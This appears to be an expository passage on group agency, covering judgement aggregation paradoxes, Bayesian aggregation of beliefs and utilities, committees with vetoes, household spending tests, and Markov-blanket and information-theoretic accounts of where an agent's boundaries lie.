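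The proof also applies to a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule, and even a rule that the minority always wins, because it does not rely on majority voting.

### What each way out costs

A group can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by giving up one of the requirements. Courts often give up systematicity by voting on the premises and deriving the verdict from the results. The three judges would then find the defendant liable, and their votes on liability itself would not count.

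Deciding by premises works well when everyone agrees on which questions are the premises, as the law may ensure in court. Elsewhere, as List and Pettit point out, one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Someone who is sure that the defendant isn't liable could infer that there was no contract or no breach. The procedure also gives members a reason to vote insincerely. Judge 1, who thinks there was a contract but that the defendant isn't liable, could secure a "not liable" verdict by voting that there was no contract.

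Another way to give up systematicity is to take the questions in sequence. The group votes on each question unless its earlier answers already settle the matter. The drawback is that the order can change the result, even if every judge votes sincerely:

| Order of questions | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | Yes | Yes | Yes (forced) |
| Liability, contract, breach | Yes | No (forced) | No |
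| Liability, breach, contract | No (forced) | Yes | No |

Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the verdict or the court's reason for it. A political party might be stuck with a policy just because of which issues happened to come up in January.

Pettit suggests a more flexible procedure, in which the members check each new vote against the earlier ones and, if they find an inconsistency, discuss whether to reverse the new vote or one of the earlier ones that conflict with it. The order of the votes then matters less, but the procedure doesn't guarantee an answer. If nobody gives way, the group has failed to make up its mind and may have to dissolve.

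A group can instead give up anonymity and let one person's judgements count as its own. The group's judgements will then be as consistent as that person's. But Pettit notes that the result may be one powerful individual with many helpers rather than a group agent. Companies tend to use a milder version, in which the directors have the authority to keep the company's position coherent but may face a shareholder revolt.

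Universal domain is harder to give up deliberately, because it depends on what the members happen to think. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that a group with an odd number of members can avoid the paradox if they can line up so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand to one side of all those who say no. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on everything, so the majority's judgements are consistent if that person's are. Our three judges can't line up this way. With judge 3 in the middle, the one "yes" on liability stands between two "no"s. With either of the others in the middle, the two judges who say yes to one of the premises stand at opposite ends. Discussion might lead a group to opinions that can be ordered this way, but it isn't guaranteed to.

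The last practical option is to give up completeness, by accepting a judgement only if a large majority supports it. If there are *k* questions, requiring a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* always gives consistent results. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject any one accepted judgement, so the dissenters on all *k* questions together are fewer than the whole group. At least one member must therefore agree with everything the group accepts, and because that member's opinions are consistent, the group's judgements are too. The court has three questions, so it would need more than two-thirds, which for three judges means all of them. They are unanimous about nothing, so they could not decide the case. List and Pettit doubt that many groups could get anything done this way.

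### A decision that every member rejects

List and Pettit also describe a company whose employees own it. They are considering whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Suppose there are three of them:

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Sacrifice pay? |
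|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company decides by premises, it will buy the guard, even though all three workers think it shouldn't. Anyone who predicted the decision by asking each worker about the sacrifice would get it wrong.

The case is a direct challenge to Quinton's view that a group's attitudes are just those of all or most of its members. It also illustrates a more general argument for the autonomy of group agents:

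1. An agent needs attitudes that are consistent enough to act on.
2. A group that takes its answer to each connected question from its members' answers to that question cannot be sure of having such attitudes.
3. A group that is reliably an agent must therefore be prepared to adopt answers that most of its members reject.
4. An answer that most members reject is not a summary of what the members think about the question.

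Pettit concludes that such a group has a mind of its own. The argument is much weaker for a group that has only one question to answer, or whose members are so alike that their majority judgements never conflict. Premise 2 also allows a group to answer very few questions, though a company that did so would probably not last long.

Even when a group has a mind of its own, its judgements depend on its members. Philosophers say that group facts supervene on facts about individuals if the group facts cannot differ unless some facts about the individuals differ. Suppose that in a second court, judges 1 and 2 both think there was no contract, and judge 3 has the same opinions as in the court above. The votes on liability are no, no and yes in both courts. Yet if both decide by premises, the first finds the defendant liable and the second does not. The verdict therefore doesn't supervene on the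 judges' opinions about liability alone.

Given the voting rule, the judges' opinions about all three questions, taken together, determine the group's verdict. List and Pettit call this holistic supervenience. If the judges use Pettit's more flexible procedure, their initial opinions may not be enough to determine it, because the verdict also depends on who gives way in the discussion, which is still a fact about the judges.

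### Do the members and the rule explain everything?

An individualist will find this concession decisive. If three workers' opinions and a rule they have adopted determine what the company does, they seem to explain it too. Saying that the company judges the sacrifice worthwhile would add nothing to the explanation.

One reply is that the group's judgement is often the more useful explanation because it leaves out irrelevant detail. Each judge can have any of four combinations of views on contract and breach, so there are 64 combinations for the three of them. If they vote on each premise separately, 16 of these lead to a finding of liability. Most of the judges personally agree with that verdict in ten of the 16 and reject it in the other six. A lawyer who wants to know how the court will treat a related claim needs to know what the court held, but may have little need to know which of the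 16 combinations lay behind it.

The members also rely on the group's judgement. The worker who orders the guard acts on what the company has decided, against their own opinion. An explanation of the order has to include what the workers take the company's position to be, because their own opinions about pay and safety alone would make the order look like a mistake.

The individualist can accept all this and still hold that only individuals act. People's beliefs about the company's position can affect what they do even if the company has no mind, just as children's beliefs about Father Christmas affect when they go to bed. But unlike Father Christmas, the company has a position that the workers can look up and get wrong, and that helps to predict what will happen next. And even if neurons could explain everything a judge does, we wouldn't conclude that the judge has no opinions. An explanation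 in terms of individuals therefore doesn't by itself rule out a group agent. This doesn't prove that there is one, which depends partly on whether having a mind is more than being usefully interpretable as having one.

### From judgements to actions

Consistent judgements are not enough to make a group an agent. A pollster could ask the dentist, the goalkeeper and the piano tuner the court's questions, then apply the premise rule to their answers. The resulting judgements would be consistent, though most of the three might reject one of them. But none of the three would act on these judgements, and they might never hear about them.

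The missing element is what Pettit calls acquiescence. The members of a group agent do what the group requires of them and accept that others will do their parts too. They must do this intentionally, at least in the sense of foreseeing that they are contributing to what the group does. So a courier who unwittingly delivers parcels for a smuggling ring is not a member, even if the ring's books list the courier as one. But acquiescence need not be voluntary. Someone who takes a factory job to avoid starving still acquiesces in the company's decisions.

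Pettit holds that people become a group agent by undertaking to reason together as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds it hard to see how they could do this unless they were already a group agent.

The puzzle looks less serious if people can act together without forming a group agent, as two friends do when they move a table. Three founders could adopt a voting rule together in this way. Any of them could also notice, as an individual, that the group's first few votes were inconsistent, and suggest reopening one. A group agent might then develop gradually, as the founders come to rely on the rule for more of their decisions.

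### Groups that keep their word

Outsiders need some way to tell whether a group has a mind of its own. Pettit (2014), in *How to tell if a group is an agent*, claims that we recognise group agents mainly by dealing with them as partners we can hold to their word. The group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments, as people can. He denies that they are mere fronts for individuals.

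Pettit's later account explains why groups are good at making commitments. Suppose you tell a friend that you intend to come to dinner, and then don't. You could offer the excuse that you had misread your own mind, or that you had changed it. In Pettit's terms, you *avow* an intention if you give up the first excuse in advance, and *pledge* it if you give up both.

A company can't use the first excuse. When its authorised spokesperson announces that it intends to refund its customers, the announcement creates that intention rather than reporting one the company already had, because the members are prepared to act on what the spokesperson says. The company can also give up the second excuse if a reputation for reliability is worth enough to it.

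This power depends on the members acting on the group's commitments. If a ferry company announces that safety comes first but everyone on its ships ignores the announcement, it would be odd to say the company has that goal merely because an authorised person said so. A commitment is therefore good evidence of group agency only when the group tends to keep it.

It is also unclear whether every group agent must be able to make commitments. A group of volunteers might repair mountain paths, voting on what to do and recording their decisions in a notebook, without ever communicating with outsiders. When a stream floods a path, they build a detour. They can't be recognised in the way Pettit describes, because nobody outside the group has ever made an agreement with them, yet they fit his account of a group agent. He holds that the ability to make commitments comes with having an authorised voice,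 and these volunteers could write to a landowner and promise to clear a path by spring.

Now suppose there are no meetings and no notebook. Volunteers who find a fallen tree or a flooded path leave a painted mark, and others respond to it. They know they are contributing to a common effort, and they keep the paths open despite floods and changes in who volunteers. This group seems to be as flexible as an ant colony, which Pettit accepts as a kind of agent, but nobody has the authority to promise anything on its behalf. Pettit could say that the marks are its voice, but then a group could have a voice without being able to make commitments. It seems more plausible that people can form a group agent without an authorised voice, and that making commitments is only one way of showing that a group is an agent.

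People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a company as a separate agent when it isn't one. A company with one owner and no staff can sign and honour contracts for decades, yet it may still be only a front for its owner. A supplier who only wants to get paid has little reason to check whether it is.

An observer can't ask the silent volunteers what they are trying to achieve, and has to work it out from their choices. If a storm blocks both the path to the school and the path to the hunting lodge, which one they clear first is evidence of their goal.

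## When a group's preferences can be written as one agent's

Decision theorists have an exact way to infer a group's goals from choices like those of the silent volunteers. They check whether the group always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. By this criterion, a group is one agent if one utility function over outcomes and one set of probabilities fit its choices. The function has to fit many choices, because anyone can make one up afterwards to fit a single choice.

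Economists model households, firms and governments as single agents, without modelling the people in them. Dietrich (2021) asks in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* whether such an agent could emerge from members who want and believe different things.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The classic positive answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered choices between lotteries, which lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. His theorem has three premises:

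1. Each member maximises expected utility.
2. The group maximises expected utility.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*

By premise 3, the group's expected utility for a lottery depends only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities for the two lotteries, and by premise 2 the same is true of the group. The group's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant. The premises allow zero or negative weights, but stronger versions of premise 3 make all the weights positive.

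Suppose two volunteers, Rosa and Emil, have time for one job. Rosa walks her children to school, and Emil hunts. Clearing the school path is worth 1 to Rosa and 0 to Emil, clearing the lodge path is worth 0 to Rosa and 1 to Emil, and mending a bridge is worth 0.6 to each. If each person's utilities have a weight of 0.5, the bridge scores 0.6 and each path 0.5, so the group mends the bridge. If Rosa's weight is 0.7 and Emil's is 0.3, the school path scores highest, at 0.7. An observer who knew both utility functions could infer the weights from the group's choices.

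Premise 2 is more demanding than it looks. With equal weights, the group is indifferent between the two paths, so it must also be indifferent between choosing either path outright and tossing a coin. But Rosa and Emil might well prefer the toss, because it gives each of them a chance of getting the path they want. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. A group that prefers the toss isn't maximising expected utility if the outcome is only which path it clears, though it may be if the outcome also includes whether the procedure was fair.

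Maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities is not enough to make a group one agent. For example, a dentist, a goalkeeper and a piano tuner who have never met maximise the sum of their utilities.

### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what can happen when people don't. Two gentlemen may fight a duel to the death at dawn, or call it off. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and no duel at 0, and each is 85 per cent sure that he will win. So each expects to gain from the duel:

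0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

But one man will win and the other will die, so their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. A single agent that gave the two men equal weight would refuse the duel whatever it believed about the odds. With unequal weights that add up to 1, it would still refuse at any odds unless one man's weight were above 5/6.

The duel is an instance of a general problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its utilities only from their utilities. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when there is another that every member prefers. They proved that such a procedure must be dictatorial about beliefs, meaning the group always takes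 its probabilities from one member.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, found a similar problem even when the procedure only has to work for one fixed group. If the members' beliefs and tastes are different enough, a weak requirement to respect unanimous preferences leads to a dictator, and a strong one leaves no solution. Exceptions are possible when, for example, one member's beliefs are a blend of the others'.

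One can avoid these results by denying that a group should always respect unanimity. The gentlemen agree on the duel only because their opposite tastes and beliefs cancel out. Mongin (2016), in a paper written in 1997, called this spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose that unanimous indifference should bind the group only when the members also agree on how likely the outcomes are. They prove that a group meets this condition if and only if its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. With equal weights, the pair would give each man a 50 per cent chance of winning and refuse to duel.

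Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest another test, which the members pass if some shared belief would give them all the same preference. The duellists fail because each man would want the duel only if his chance of winning were above 5/6, and both chances can't be that high.

Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose two directors each put a project's chance of success at 60 per cent, but one has seen a bad engineering report and the other a bad sales forecast. If they shared what they had seen, both might want to cancel the project. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects to the condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler because it can require a group to follow preferences that all its members would drop if they pooled their information.

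A group that refuses a duel both its members want resembles the company in List and Pettit's example, which buys a safety guard that every worker would reject. But the company's workers follow its procedure, while nothing in the story stops the two men from duelling. To predict whether they will, we should model them separately, unless a magistrate or an agreed rule can stop them.

### A group that learns

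Dietrich points out that a rational agent must also revise its beliefs properly when it learns something. The standard method is Bayes' rule. The agent drops the possibilities that the new information rules out, then scales up the probabilities of the rest so they add up to 1.

In Dietrich's version of the duel, the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon and will win with it. Both men then learn that nobody has a better weapon. Their probabilities change as follows:

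| | First stronger | Second stronger | Second better armed | First stronger, after the news | Second stronger, after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Second man | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

An agent that started with the average probabilities in the last row should raise its probability that the first man is stronger from 0.50 to 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. Averaging the men's new opinions gives only 0.72. This difference can change the group's decision. The second man in this version doesn't mind dying, so the men's average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. The duel is then worth about 0.08 using the probability from Bayes' rule, but −0.19 using the new average. A group that keeps averaging can't stick to a plan, and someone could offer it a series of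 bets that it would accept and be certain to lose money on overall.

The remedy is to combine beliefs by a geometric average, which multiplies the members' probabilities instead of adding them:

*P*(*s*) = *P*₁(*s*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*s*)^β₂ × … × *P*ₙ(*s*)^βₙ ÷ *Z*

The weights β add up to 1, and *Z* is the number that makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. The news multiplies the first man's probability for each surviving possibility by 1/0.9 and the second man's by 1/0.3. Each man's factor is the same for every surviving possibility, so it cancels when *Z* rescales the group's probabilities. The group therefore reaches about 0.80 whether the men update before or after they pool their beliefs. Dietrich proves that, when there are at least three possible states of the world and under some mild conditions, a group is fully rational only if it combines beliefs geometrically and utilities by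 a weighted sum.

### Would the members gain?

These results don't show whether anyone would want to join such a group. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) studies this question in a model where an agent is just a probability distribution over outcomes. A higher probability stands for a stronger preference, on the assumption that an agent tends to bring about what it favours. An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. This measure suits language models, because training raises the log-probability they give to the text they see.

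Agent *i* gains from joining a group with distribution *P* if its average welfare is higher under *P* than under its own distribution:

Σ *P*(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*) > Σ *P*ᵢ(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*)

Imagine two cooks who both make soup on most days. Otherwise the first almost always makes curry and the second almost always makes fish. If they share a kitchen with equal weights, the two ways of pooling give very different menus:

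| | Soup | Curry | Fish | Average welfare of each cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cook alone | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | −0.62 |
| Second cook alone | 70% | 0.1% | 29.9% | −0.62 |
| Ordinary average | 70% | 15% | 15% | −1.47 |
| Geometric average | 95.3% | 2.35% | 2.35% | −0.53 |

Both cooks lose from ordinary averaging and gain from geometric averaging, which favours the dish they both like and nearly eliminates the ones that either cook rejects.

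Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging can never make one member better off without making another worse off, however many outcomes there are. It is like drawing lots for who decides, where a member loses when someone with opposite tastes wins. Geometric averaging can make every member better off, but only if there are at least three outcomes. If the cooks made only soup and curry, the pooled probability of soup would lie between their own probabilities. If both preferred soup, the one who preferred it more strongly would lose, and if they preferred different dishes, both would lose.

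Even with three or more outcomes, some sets of agents are so incompatible that no choice of positive weights makes them all better off. An agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own sub-agents loses, as when a merger helps a department but harms one of its teams.

The model is a doubtful test of whether a group is real. Lee and colleagues show that any agent's distribution can be written as the geometric average of the distributions of any number of different sub-agents, so being able to split an agent this way is no evidence that the sub-agents exist. The welfare measure is also questionable outside machine learning. For example, a cook who makes soup on 70 per cent of days because they enjoy variety is unlikely to want to make it on 95 per cent.

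### Committees with vetoes

The groups considered so far can rank any two options or treat them as equally good, but many committees can't. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes a two-member committee that chooses pizza toppings and makes a change only if nobody objects. One member always prefers a pizza with pepperoni to one without it, and the other feels the same way about mushrooms. If they have a plain cheese pizza, they will accept either topping. But once they have one topping, they refuse to swap it for the other, so what they end up eating depends on which they are offered first.

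Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argues that this is not irrational. A trader can exploit an agent that will pay for each swap in a circle, like the one from apple to banana to cherry and back. The committee never completes such a circle, because each swap it accepts makes some member better off and none worse off.

Wentworth also shows that any preferences over a finite number of options match those of some committee with vetoes, if they contain no such circles. We can plot the options in a space with one dimension per member, so that the committee rejects any move that goes down in at least one dimension. The pizza committee needs two dimensions. This also works when a system's preferences depend on its history, if we include that history in its state. In a market, for example, what traders buy depends on how past trades have distributed wealth among them, even at the same prices.

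The match works in both directions, so we can't use it to distinguish a committee from one person who is torn between two things. Wentworth suggests that people generally behave like such committees. If so, requiring agents to have complete preferences would rule out most people, as well as most companies.

### Why the members might give up their vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether incomplete preferences are harmless. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that members with vetoes often have a reason to agree to act as one maximiser. In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive three random offers to replace it. They accept an offer only if both prefer it to their current pizza. They won't trade mushroom for anchovy, because John dislikes anchovy, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David loves anchovy, so they may be stuck with mushroom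 even though both prefer pepperoni.

They could agree in advance that John will allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy if David will allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. To keep the bargain fair, they can use a random draw to decide whether each concession applies. Suppose they start with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. If John's concession always applies and David's applies with probability 2/3, their chances of ending with each pizza are:

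| | John's utility | David's utility | Chance without the deal | Chance with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

The only change is that part of the chance of getting mushroom becomes a chance of getting pepperoni, so both men gain. If the draw activates both concessions, the pair has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

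Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal like this is available whenever the group prefers some option *B* to an option *A* but can't rank a third option *C* against either. If no three options are related this way, a utility function already fits the group's preferences, giving equal utility to options the group can't rank. By this standard, the committee stuck between pepperoni and mushrooms already had a utility function. It would no longer have one if someone offered a slightly larger mushroom pizza, because the committee would prefer that to the ordinary mushroom pizza but would still refuse to swap either one for pepperoni, or pepperoni for either.

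The argument depends on several assumptions. John and David must agree on how likely the various offers are. If they don't, there may be no odds that suit both, though they might be able to bet on their disagreement instead. The argument also assumes that they plan ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade, so they never accept a worse pizza in the hope of swapping it for a better one. Wentworth and Lorell think a version with farsighted traders would work, but the deal would then have to cover how the traders respond to time and new information. Bargaining could also break down, or take more time and effort than the deal is worth.

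Even a good agreement needs a way to hold the parties to it. Once John and David have an anchovy pizza, David would rather keep it than let John swap it for pepperoni. The pair will act as one maximiser only if David can't cancel the agreement alone. Gilbert likewise requires that no party can cancel a joint commitment alone.

### A test on household spending

Couples are a good place to look for such agreements because they share a budget and have years to bargain over it. *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) used Canadian household spending surveys to test whether couples spend as a single consumer would.

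If a household maximises one utility function, its responses to prices must be symmetric. Suppose the price of wine rises slightly, and the household receives just enough extra money to make up for it. If it then buys more cinema tickets, an equal rise in the price of cinema tickets, with the same kind of compensation, must increase its purchases of wine by the same amount. In general, let *x*ᵢ be the amount of good *i* that the household buys, *p*ⱼ the price of good *j*, and *m* its total spending. The compensated effect of the price of *j* on purchases of *i* is

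*S*ᵢⱼ = ∂*x*ᵢ/∂*p*ⱼ + *x*ⱼ ∂*x*ᵢ/∂*m*

and for a single consumer *S*ᵢⱼ = *S*ⱼᵢ. This is because a consumer with one utility function spends the least money that will reach a given level of utility. The amount bought of each good is the derivative of that least cost with respect to the good's price, so *S*ᵢⱼ and *S*ⱼᵢ are the same second derivative taken in a different order.

A single consumer must also pool income, so that spending depends on the household's total income and not on who earned it.

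Browning and Chiappori found that people living alone passed the symmetry test, while couples failed both that test and the test of income pooling. If couples had failed the symmetry test only because consumer theory was wrong or the surveys were poor, we would expect single people to fail it too. But passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because noisy data can hide a real violation.

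Browning and Chiappori then tested a model in which partners keep separate utility functions but spend efficiently, so that no other use of the money would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Such a couple acts as if it maximised

μ*u*₁ + (1 − μ)*u*₂

where μ is the first partner's influence. This looks like Harsanyi's weighted sum, except that μ can change with prices and incomes. A rise in one partner's wages, for instance, might give that partner more say. The price effects then have the form

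*S*ᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ

where σ is symmetric, *b*ⱼ measures how much the compensated price change shifts influence between the partners, and *a*ᵢ measures how much a shift in influence changes purchases of good *i*. Mathematicians call the table of products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ a matrix of rank one. The couples' spending was consistent with all the restrictions that this model implies.

Couples therefore seem to behave like two people who bargain efficiently, not like one consumer, because the terms of their bargain can change. *Demand Properties in Household Nash Equilibrium* notes that the efficiency assumption fails in some models where partners don't cooperate.

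According to the same work, the extra matrix has rank *k* − 1 for an efficient household with *k* members. In principle, spending data could therefore give a rough idea of how many people have a say in a household's decisions. The method only picks up influence that shifts, so two partners whose influence never changed would look like one consumer. If a couple's spending required a matrix of rank two, the survey might have missed a third decision-maker, such as a parent who lives elsewhere and pays the rent.

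## Boundaries drawn by dependence and information

One proposal puts the edge of a super-agent where dependence between agents weakens, or where all of it has to pass through a few channels. This could help decide who belongs to a household. A parent who pays a couple's rent from another town affects what the couple buys, but so do the landlord and the couple's employers. People who live together adjust to each other in many ways every day, while the landlord affects them mainly through the rent.

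Dependence can be functional or statistical. One part depends functionally on another if it can't do its work without the other, as a baker depends on a miller in a dependency binding. Two things depend statistically on each other if knowing about one helps to predict the other. For example, two umbrella shops at opposite ends of a city sell well on the same days, though neither needs the other. A bakery can't bake without gas, but if the gas has never failed, the state of the supply doesn't help predict how many loaves the bakery will make. A purely statistical test could therefore group the umbrella shops together and miss the bakery's need for gas.

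### Markov blankets

The best-known statistical boundary is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 to simplify reasoning about many uncertain quantities. Let μ be the variables inside a system, η those outside, and *b* some variables in between. Then *b* is a Markov blanket if

*p*(μ, η | *b*) = *p*(μ | *b*) × *p*(η | *b*)

In other words, once we know *b*, learning about the outside doesn't help us predict the inside, or the reverse.

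*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm, simplified here to five variables. Motion in a house can set off the alarm, and two neighbours, Gloria and John, may phone the owner when they hear it. John has tinnitus, so he sometimes phones when there is no alarm.

motion → alarm → Gloria phones

alarm → John phones ← tinnitus

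The blanket around John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. Suppose the alarm rings on 10 per cent of nights. John phones on 90 per cent of those nights and on 10 per cent of the others, while Gloria phones only if it rings. Without other information, the chance that John phones is 18 per cent. If Gloria has phoned, it rises to 90 per cent. But if the owner knows that the alarm is ringing, the chance is 90 per cent whether Gloria phones or not.

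In a network of this kind, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For example, the blanket around John's tinnitus includes the alarm because both can cause him to phone, although neither affects the other. If John phones and the alarm turns out to be silent, his tinnitus becomes a more likely explanation for the call.

### Blankets within blankets

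The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to define what counts as a thing. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) divides a blanket into sensory states, which internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which external states do not directly influence. In a simple model of a bacterium, the cell's surface is sensory and the filaments beneath it are active. In a bakery, incoming orders might be sensory states, outgoing loaves active states, and recipes and staff rotas internal states.

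According to Friston's free energy principle, we can describe anything that keeps such a blanket in a steady state as if it inferred what is happening outside and acted to stay in its usual condition. Even very simple things would then have something like beliefs and goals.

The method also works at larger scales. *Parcels and particles* (2020) groups states into "particles", each with its own blanket, and then summarises each particle by the main patterns in its blanket states. It uses these summaries as the variables at the next scale and repeats the procedure. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) applies this to a simulated soup of particles, moving up from molecules to cells to communities. In the same way, a baker could be a particle within a bakery, and the bakery a particle within a town's food trade.

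This still doesn't explain why the members of a group stay together. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) suggests they do so when they share expectations about how their own and each other's behaviour will affect what they observe. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) adds that each level can keep some autonomy while the larger system constrains it.

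### Critch's directed boundaries

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in a 2022 series of essays on boundaries, uses a version that takes the direction of time into account. Critch divides the world into a system's viscera *V*, its active boundary *A*, its passive boundary *P* and its environment *E*. The viscera mainly control the active boundary, and the environment mainly controls the passive one. Two quantities measure how much leaks past the boundary from one moment to the next:

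infiltration = *I*(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)

exfiltration = *I*(*E*′, *P*′ ; *V* | *E*, *A*, *P*)

A prime marks the next moment. *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) is the mutual information between *X* and *Y* given *Z*, which is the average number of bits by which learning *X* reduces our uncertainty about *Y* if we already know *Z*. A perfect boundary has no infiltration or exfiltration, but real boundaries have a little. Suppose a customer hears through a thin wall that the bakery will raise its prices tomorrow, and stocks up on bread. The bakery's plans have affected its environment without passing through the counter, so there is exfiltration.

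This is a useful measure of how well sealed a group is, but it doesn't identify what binds the group together. If the dentist, the goalkeeper and the piano tuner each have a perfect boundary and are unconnected, their three boundaries together form a perfect boundary around all three.

### Too many blankets

Hallgren (2025), in *Open Questions In Collective Agency*, calls this the promiscuity problem. A person's cells, organs and whole body each have a blanket, and perhaps their social group does too, but the mathematics doesn't identify which of these blankets enclose agents. In a network like the alarm example, any set of variables has a blanket, even an odd pair like the motion and Gloria's call, whose blanket is the alarm.

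A blanket may also include things that clearly belong outside. Bruineberg and colleagues consider a doctor who taps a patient's knee with a hammer. Both the hammer and a command from the patient's brain can activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If we treat the brain's command as internal, the hammer is another cause of the same effect, so it becomes part of the patient's blanket.

We could fix this by adding the tendon to the model. The hammer acts on the spine only by stretching the tendon, so the tendon would take the hammer's place in the blanket. But we could always add another intermediate step, so the location of the blanket depends on how detailed we make the model. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that blankets are features of models. They call blankets understood this way "Pearl blankets", to distinguish them from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real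 boundaries in the world.

They make a similar complaint about Friston's 2013 simulation, in which particles drifting in a fluid seem to form a cell with a membrane. Friston picked the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and then found the blanket around them. He counted electrochemical influences but ignored the Newtonian forces that are also in the simulation. Someone who chose a different inside, or counted different influences, might have found a different membrane.

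Some of Friston's work defines a blanket by the direct influences between variables, while later work defines it by statistical independence, as in the formula above. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) proves by counterexample that neither condition implies the other.

The absence of direct influence doesn't guarantee statistical independence. Suppose a baker and a customer communicate only through a letterbox. Neither directly influences the other, so the letterbox seems to be a blanket between them. But if they arranged yesterday to meet on Friday, their plans still match today, when the letterbox is empty, so knowing its present state doesn't make their plans independent. Conversely, two direct influences might happen to cancel out, leaving the inside and outside statistically independent.

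Friston and colleagues accept that the conditions are distinct. They reply that the free energy principle applies only to systems that meet both, a restriction that early versions of the theory didn't make explicit. They also work out a form of dynamics that meets both conditions. Their reply repairs the definition but doesn't help us choose between the many blankets that satisfy it.

Other replies make blankets a matter of degree. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers critics who think that some interesting systems have no blankets. It cites work on "soft" blankets, which may leak, and on an index that is zero when the blanket is perfect. As systems gain dimensions, the probability of finding a blanket between some of their parts approaches 1. This eases the worry that blankets are rare, but it makes the promiscuity problem worse.

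Some defenders would accept a boundary that is less than fully real. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) places interpretations of Markov blankets on a continuum from useful tool to real feature of the world. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) emphasizes the agent's own point of view, since an agent that wants to learn what its actions cause needs some idea of where it ends and the world begins.

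*A Matter of Time* (2026) accepts that an organism has many overlapping blankets, not all of them real, and looks for a pattern among them. It draws on a proposal by Kiverstein and colleagues about "enabling relations", in which one component's activity helps maintain the conditions another needs to remain viable. This reintroduces functional dependence as a criterion, which would include the bakery's gas supply and exclude the umbrella shops. But a bakery and its customers also help keep each other going, so we would still need to decide how much mutual support is enough.

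### Individuality as a matter of degree

In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020), David Krakauer and colleagues propose that individuals are collections that carry information from their past into their future. If *S* is the state of a candidate individual, *E* the state of its environment and *S*′ its next state, they distinguish three measures:

- organismal individuality, *I*(*S*; *S*′), is how well its present state predicts its next one
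- colonial individuality, *I*(*S*; *S*′ | *E*), is how much its present state adds if we already know the environment
- environmentally driven individuality, *I*(*E*; *S*′ | *S*), is how much the environment adds if we already know its present state.

Because these are quantities, a group can be more or less of an individual, and it doesn't need a membrane or a wall.

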